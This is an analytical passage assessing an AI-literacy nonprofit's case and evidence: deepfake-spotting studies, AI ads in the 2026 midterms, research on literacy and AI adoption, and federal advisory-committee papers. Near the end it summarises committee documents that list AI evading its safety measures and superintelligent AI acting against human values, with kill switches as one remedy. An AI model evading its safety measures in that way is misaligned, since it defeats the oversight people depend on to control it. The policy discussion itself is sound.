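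The result is awkward for AIandYou because its usual lessons on how AI works most resemble the explanation of how AI makes images. That explanation made people less willing to share fakes they had recognized, but this effect had also disappeared two weeks later. AIandYou's AI voiceover was closer to the more successful method because it gave people an example. But hearing one cloned voice doesn't teach listeners which flaws to listen for, and Geissler and colleagues tested only images. Only 26 of the 1,112 participants in their final sample were Hispanic, too few to show how well the lessons work for AIandYou's main audience.

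Games have had mixed results too. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that a popular online game about misinformation helped people tell true Indian headlines from fake ones.

A voter might ask a chatbot for help instead, but researchers at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found this unreliable when they tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made themselves.

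### The 2026 midterms

AIandYou does not appear to have run a comparable campaign for the November 2026 midterms, though it may have posted material on its website without announcing it. If it did nothing, the timing was unfortunate, because the AI campaign ads it had warned about appeared in large numbers during that election.

Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that political groups spent over 3,000 times as much promoting such ads in the midterms as in the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, put the comparable 2024 figure at about $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project considers its count of AI ads almost certainly too low because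 AI is hard to detect.

Disclosure was also rare. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported in October that more than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose that they contained AI. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) attributes this to a patchwork of state laws. More notices might not have helped much. Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators that research has not clearly shown that they work.

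The best-known target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reports that a Republican group paid six figures for a campaign with a deepfake of him in a dress, singing a parody of "Favorite Things". Few viewers can have thought the performance was real, so teaching them to spot fakes would have done little to reduce its effect. The deepfake also came from an organized group with a large budget, whereas Gonzales had emphasized people working from their living rooms.

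Talarico won. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that the ads had failed to sway voters. Javaid also reported that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. The losses alone are weak evidence that the ads failed, since the party might have done even worse without them.

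Older kinds of misinformation also continued. Before the midterms, monitors of Spanish-language radio noticed more claims that the 2020 election had been stolen, according to Caplin News' *Watchdogs sound alarm over disinformation on Spanish-language radio ahead of midterms*. Real presenters can make such claims, and knowing how AI works won't help voters judge whether the claims are true.

The personalized persuasion that Gonzales predicted for 2024 may still come. Javaid (2026) reported in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them target future ads at very specific audiences.

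## What is Gonzales's case for AI literacy, and does the evidence support it?

Gonzales argues that people who don't understand AI will neither adopt it nor guard against it, so plain teaching can narrow the AI divide. Surveys support her view that some communities know less about AI than others. But seven studies published in 2025 found that people who know less about AI are usually more willing to use it. Her case for AI literacy is therefore stronger when the goal is to protect people than when it is to spread the technology.

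### The argument

Gonzales made her case most fully at a panel discussion in April 2023, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023). She began by saying that many people thought AI had arrived with ChatGPT, released five months earlier, although they had been using AI on their phones for years. Others still pictured *The Matrix* or *Star Wars*. She called these misconceptions the greatest challenge in her work, because people who don't know they are using AI see no reason to learn about it.

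She then argued that some people were being left out. She said the AI industry in Silicon Valley was "just talking to itself", with no connection to marginalized communities. She also compared the public conversation about AI education to a ladder. Schoolchildren, on the lower third, attracted a lot of investment, and so did graduate students at the top, but hardly anyone was talking about the workers in between.

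She then gave two examples of what happens to people without the basics. A Baltimore teachers' union representative had told Gonzales that companies kept offering her AI tools that would change her life. The representative didn't know what AI was, so she couldn't see how to embrace any of them. For the second example, a loan application, Gonzales said that an AI tool may count an applicant's mistakes, and that people make more mistakes on a phone, so someone who applies on one might be turned down without knowing why.

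The loan example helps her case more, because it shows how knowledge can help people deal with AI that someone else chose. An applicant who knows that the tool counts typing mistakes can type more slowly or borrow a computer. But Gonzales didn't say which lenders count mistakes or how often this leads to a refusal, and some applicants have only a phone.

Gonzales concludes that communities need simple lessons, soon, from organisations they already know. She returned to this on In AI We Trust?, in the episode *Bridging the Gap Between Technology and Communities with Susan Gonzales* (Vogel, 2025), released on 7 April 2025. The summary stresses dialogue and partnerships, and warns that everyone should be able to benefit before the "window" closes. This was another friendly interview: the host, Miriam Vogel, runs EqualAI and chaired NAIAC, the presidential advisory committee, while Gonzales was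 a member.

It is unclear what would close the window. Early users may gain a lasting advantage at work or in business, which would justify the urgency. But AI has become easier to start using. Vogel herself had pointed out at Brookings that people can now give a computer instructions in whatever language they speak.

### Who knows less about AI?

The figures behind the argument are in NAIAC's November 2023 policy paper, *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America*. It doesn't name the members who wrote it, but Gonzales very likely contributed. She had told the Brookings audience that April that the panelists would work on AI education and awareness in the coming year, and PowerToFly describes her as an AI literacy adviser to the Biden White House.

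The paper gives these shares of Americans with high and low awareness of AI in daily life:

| Group | High awareness | Low awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 40% | 21% |
| White | 34% | 28% |
| Hispanic | 23% | 39% |
| Black | 15% | 47% |

These large differences fit what Gonzales had said for years without citing figures. The figures appear to come from a Pew Research Center survey, published in February 2023, which the paper cites nearby. That survey is almost four years old and offers little evidence of how people have responded to chatbots since. The paper also doesn't adjust the figures for education, income or age, so it can't show how much of the gap has to do with race or ethnicity itself.

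There is also a gap in awareness, which is different from use. A person can talk to a chatbot every day without realizing that AI sorts job applications or picks the next video, while someone who knows exactly how the technology works may avoid it. Even if Black and Hispanic Americans now use AI as much as white Americans do, or more, the awareness gap could still be as wide as it was.

Low awareness of AI is common in every group. Since white people are the largest group, they probably make up about half of Americans with low awareness. AIandYou therefore has a decent reason to address "ordinary people", as it began to do in 2025, although the need is still most concentrated in the communities it started with.

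NAIAC also reported that 73% of Americans wanted to know more about AI. That is encouraging for anyone offering free lessons, but people who want to know more won't necessarily complete a course.

### Does understanding lead to adoption?

Gonzales said on Latina to Latina that people don't adopt tools they don't understand. The NAIAC paper similarly links a stronger understanding of AI to a more positive attitude, but gives no footnote for the claim. It also suggests that low literacy may be one cause of Americans' growing worry about AI, but its own figures fit this poorly. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, just as ChatGPT was making AI familiar to millions of people.

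Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In most of their studies, they gave people a multiple-choice quiz about AI and then measured "receptivity", meaning how inclined people were to use AI. The last column shows how receptivity changed with each additional correct answer. The scales differ, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

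| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 US undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for four writing assignments | −0.05 |
| 401 online workers | Reported use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | Readiness to adopt AI | −0.04 |
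| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks | −0.05 |
| 1,006 online participants | The same preference, for tasks that seem to need human qualities | −0.12 |
| The same study | The same preference, for tasks that don't | +0.08 |

The seventh study compared 27 countries and found that people were less receptive in countries with more AI expertise. This held after the researchers adjusted for income, education and life expectancy.

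The effects are modest but not trivial. Among the 401 online workers, those who answered ten more of the 17 questions correctly scored about 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale of how often they used AI tools. In the student study, quiz scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in willingness to use AI for an essay, so other factors account for most of it.

Tully and colleagues' explanation is that people who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical when it writes a poem or judges a joke, and this awe makes them want to use it. But for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation, people who knew more about AI were keener on it.

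Because of this reversal, part of Gonzales's argument still holds. More knowledge may well lead her small business owner to adopt AI for bookkeeping or stock control, though it may make the owner less likely to use it for writing advertisements.

Some evidence also supports her emphasis on overcoming fear. In the study of 1,000 online participants, those with higher scores were less afraid of AI's impact on humanity and thought AI was more capable, but they were slightly less ready to adopt it.

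These findings may not apply directly to AIandYou. The studies measured what people already knew, so they can't show what a lesson would do. Their quizzes also covered technical details and regulation, which go well beyond the basics AIandYou teaches. Most participants were students or people who take surveys online, whereas Gonzales worries about people who have never heard of a tool that might help them. The students also read a description of a chatbot and saw an example of its work before answering, so lack of awareness, her main concern, was no longer an obstacle.

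Gonzales could also reply that adoption was never her only aim. At Brookings she wanted workers to have "fundamental information to make decisions", and deciding not to use a tool after learning about it is one such decision. By that standard, a well-informed public that uses AI less would be a success. This is a good reply, but it means that AIandYou would need to find out whether people make better decisions, because rising use of AI wouldn't show that its lessons work.

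The study also provides a new argument for AI literacy that Gonzales could use. Tully and colleagues advise companies that they may benefit from marketing AI to people who know less about it, and warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal. A summary for marketers, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), adds that stressing AI's "magic" may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do. If companies follow this advice, they will advertise AI's "magic" to the people least able to judge such claims. According to NAIAC's figures, Black and Hispanic Americans would be overrepresented among those people.

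### A campaign, grants and a fund

NAIAC proposed a national AI literacy campaign in which government, companies and nonprofits would share the work. Its main proposals for paying for the campaign were:

- Companies would volunteer money for lessons that don't promote a particular product.
- Federal agencies, including the Department of Commerce and the Small Business Administration, would open existing grants to AI literacy.
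- An AI Literacy Fund would collect money from organisations that develop or use AI.

The condition on company money is sensible, because a chatbot company's lessons are unlikely to spend much time on when not to use a chatbot. NAIAC noted that existing digital training often taught people to use the sponsor's own tools.

NAIAC modeled the fund on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies have to pay into that fund, which makes it reliable. NAIAC instead suggested voluntary contributions, or asking Congress to consider ways to raise the money. Companies could stop giving to a voluntary fund whenever budgets were tight.

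The paper also proposed working through schools, libraries, museums and broadcasters. It suggested that unions could ask for AI training in contract negotiations and professional associations could add AI to their licensing requirements. These measures would reach the workers in the middle of Gonzales's ladder, who rarely seek out a nonprofit's website.

The evidence for the last step in the argument, that trusted local groups are the best teachers, is mostly testimony. In June 2023, NAIAC held briefings with leaders of civil rights, disability, labor and other groups. The leaders asked for lessons in several languages, adapted to each community and partly in person. Disability representatives wanted hands-on practice, and guidance on how people can tell whether AI has made a decision about them. These leaders know their communities well, but they also run the kind of organisation that would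 receive the money. The paper doesn't cite a trial showing that local teaching about AI works better than a good video, or that it narrows the divide.

AIandYou would have been eligible too, so Gonzales sat on a committee that recommended money for organisations like her own. This is hard to avoid on an advisory committee, which recruits people because they work in the field. Executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon were also members. AIandYou reported no government grants in 2024, so there is no sign that it gained from the proposal.

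The paper's official status is unclear. Its title page and headings call its contents recommendations, and *NAIAC*, an archived list from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts it under recommendations, separate from the committee's "non-decisional" documents. But a disclaimer near the end says the paper is non-decisional, makes no formal recommendations, and does not represent the views of the full committee. The disclaimer may be left over from a draft that the committee later adopted. Either way, the paper is weak evidence that all 26 members wanted a literacy fund.

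### What became of the priority for underrepresented groups?

In 2023, NAIAC prioritized underrepresented communities, along with students, workers and adults likely to lose their jobs to AI. It linked this priority to Executive Order 13985, President Biden's order on racial equity, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

Eight days later the committee approved a draft report for the new administration, MeriTalk reported. In it, NAIAC (2025) again called for a national literacy campaign, this time "for all Americans". The committee also suggested a White House summit on AI literacy, free-standing courses and certificates, and easy public materials, but it no longer proposed the AI Literacy Fund. It still mentioned women and underrepresented communities as people "most likely to be left behind", but in the explanation below the proposal rather than in the proposal itself.

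AIandYou had switched to "ordinary people" the day before. The timing suggests that both were adapting to the new administration, though neither gave a reason. Gonzales may have been involved in both changes, since PowerToFly also links her to the committee's transition team.

The purpose of literacy had also shifted. In 2023, NAIAC defined it as a basic understanding of AI's benefits, risks and opportunities. Its 2025 draft added "adoption of AI" to the definition and described low literacy and fear as barriers to widespread use. This was probably a shrewd way to appeal to an administration that wanted American AI to succeed. But it makes the case for literacy depend on knowledge leading to adoption, a link that Tully and colleagues' results call into question.

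Federal policy then moved toward schools. In April 2025, Trump signed an executive order on AI education for young people, which created a White House task force and a national student competition and promoted teacher training. California, AIandYou's home state, had already passed a law in 2024 requiring officials to consider AI literacy when they next revise school curricula. Both put more effort into teaching school students, who Gonzales thought were already getting plenty of attention.

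Workers have had more attention in 2026. In April, an episode of Vogel's podcast covered the Labor Department's plan to make American workers "AI-ready". The National Science Foundation helped pay for a workshop with a similar theme. The *AI Ready America Workshop Report* describes its four sessions, including one on AI literacy and another on state and local coordination. Gonzales asked for more help for workers in 2023, and these efforts move in that direction. But their stated audience is students, workers or the whole country. NAIAC's advice kept the priority for underrepresented groups, but it no longer appears to be a main theme of federal policy.

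### The risks she talks about

Gonzales mostly talks about harms people can face in daily life. She has warned about exclusion, unfair loan decisions, scams, and how much companies can learn from personal data. NAIAC shared her concern about data, noting that many people don't know their data helps train AI, even when a company lets them opt out.

Gonzales has paid as much attention to the stress AI can cause workers as to the jobs it might replace. At Brookings she described an article about call centers where an AI system graded every word the staff said. The companies became more efficient, but some workers found it so stressful that they quit. Gonzales thought they were leaving because the new way of working was unfamiliar, and wanted employers to explain what they were doing to help. Training might have helped some of them. Others may have understood the system and hated having every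 call monitored. Those workers would have needed a say in how the company used it, which AI literacy training doesn't provide.

Gonzales was just as blunt about the AI industry, and she clearly thinks that companies, not only individuals, need to change. She told the audience that some chief executives were promising responsible AI a week after they had "decimated their ethical AI departments". She said one company's commitment read as if someone had used a saltshaker to sprinkle it with phrases such as "aspire to" and "strive to".

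While Gonzales was a member, NAIAC discussed the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI. *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (October 2023) listed AI that evades its safety measures and superintelligent AI that acts against human values. Its remedies included public education, safety standards and "kill switches". NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (October 2023) said that arguments about existential risk should not distract from the harms AI was already causing or from its benefits.

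NAIAC's *AI Safety* (May 2024) took a similar position. It called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative" but still supported government research into them. AI has become far more capable since then. Gonzales is listed as a committee member but not among the document's six named contributors. The emphasis on existing harms matches her own, and she also reportedly took part in NIST's consortium on AI safety, but none of these three documents can be read as her personal view.

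Lessons like AIandYou's can do little to protect a person from a loss of control over AI, because users can't prevent it by changing a setting. Their value would be political, since voters who know what AI can do can better judge whether a company should be allowed to release it.
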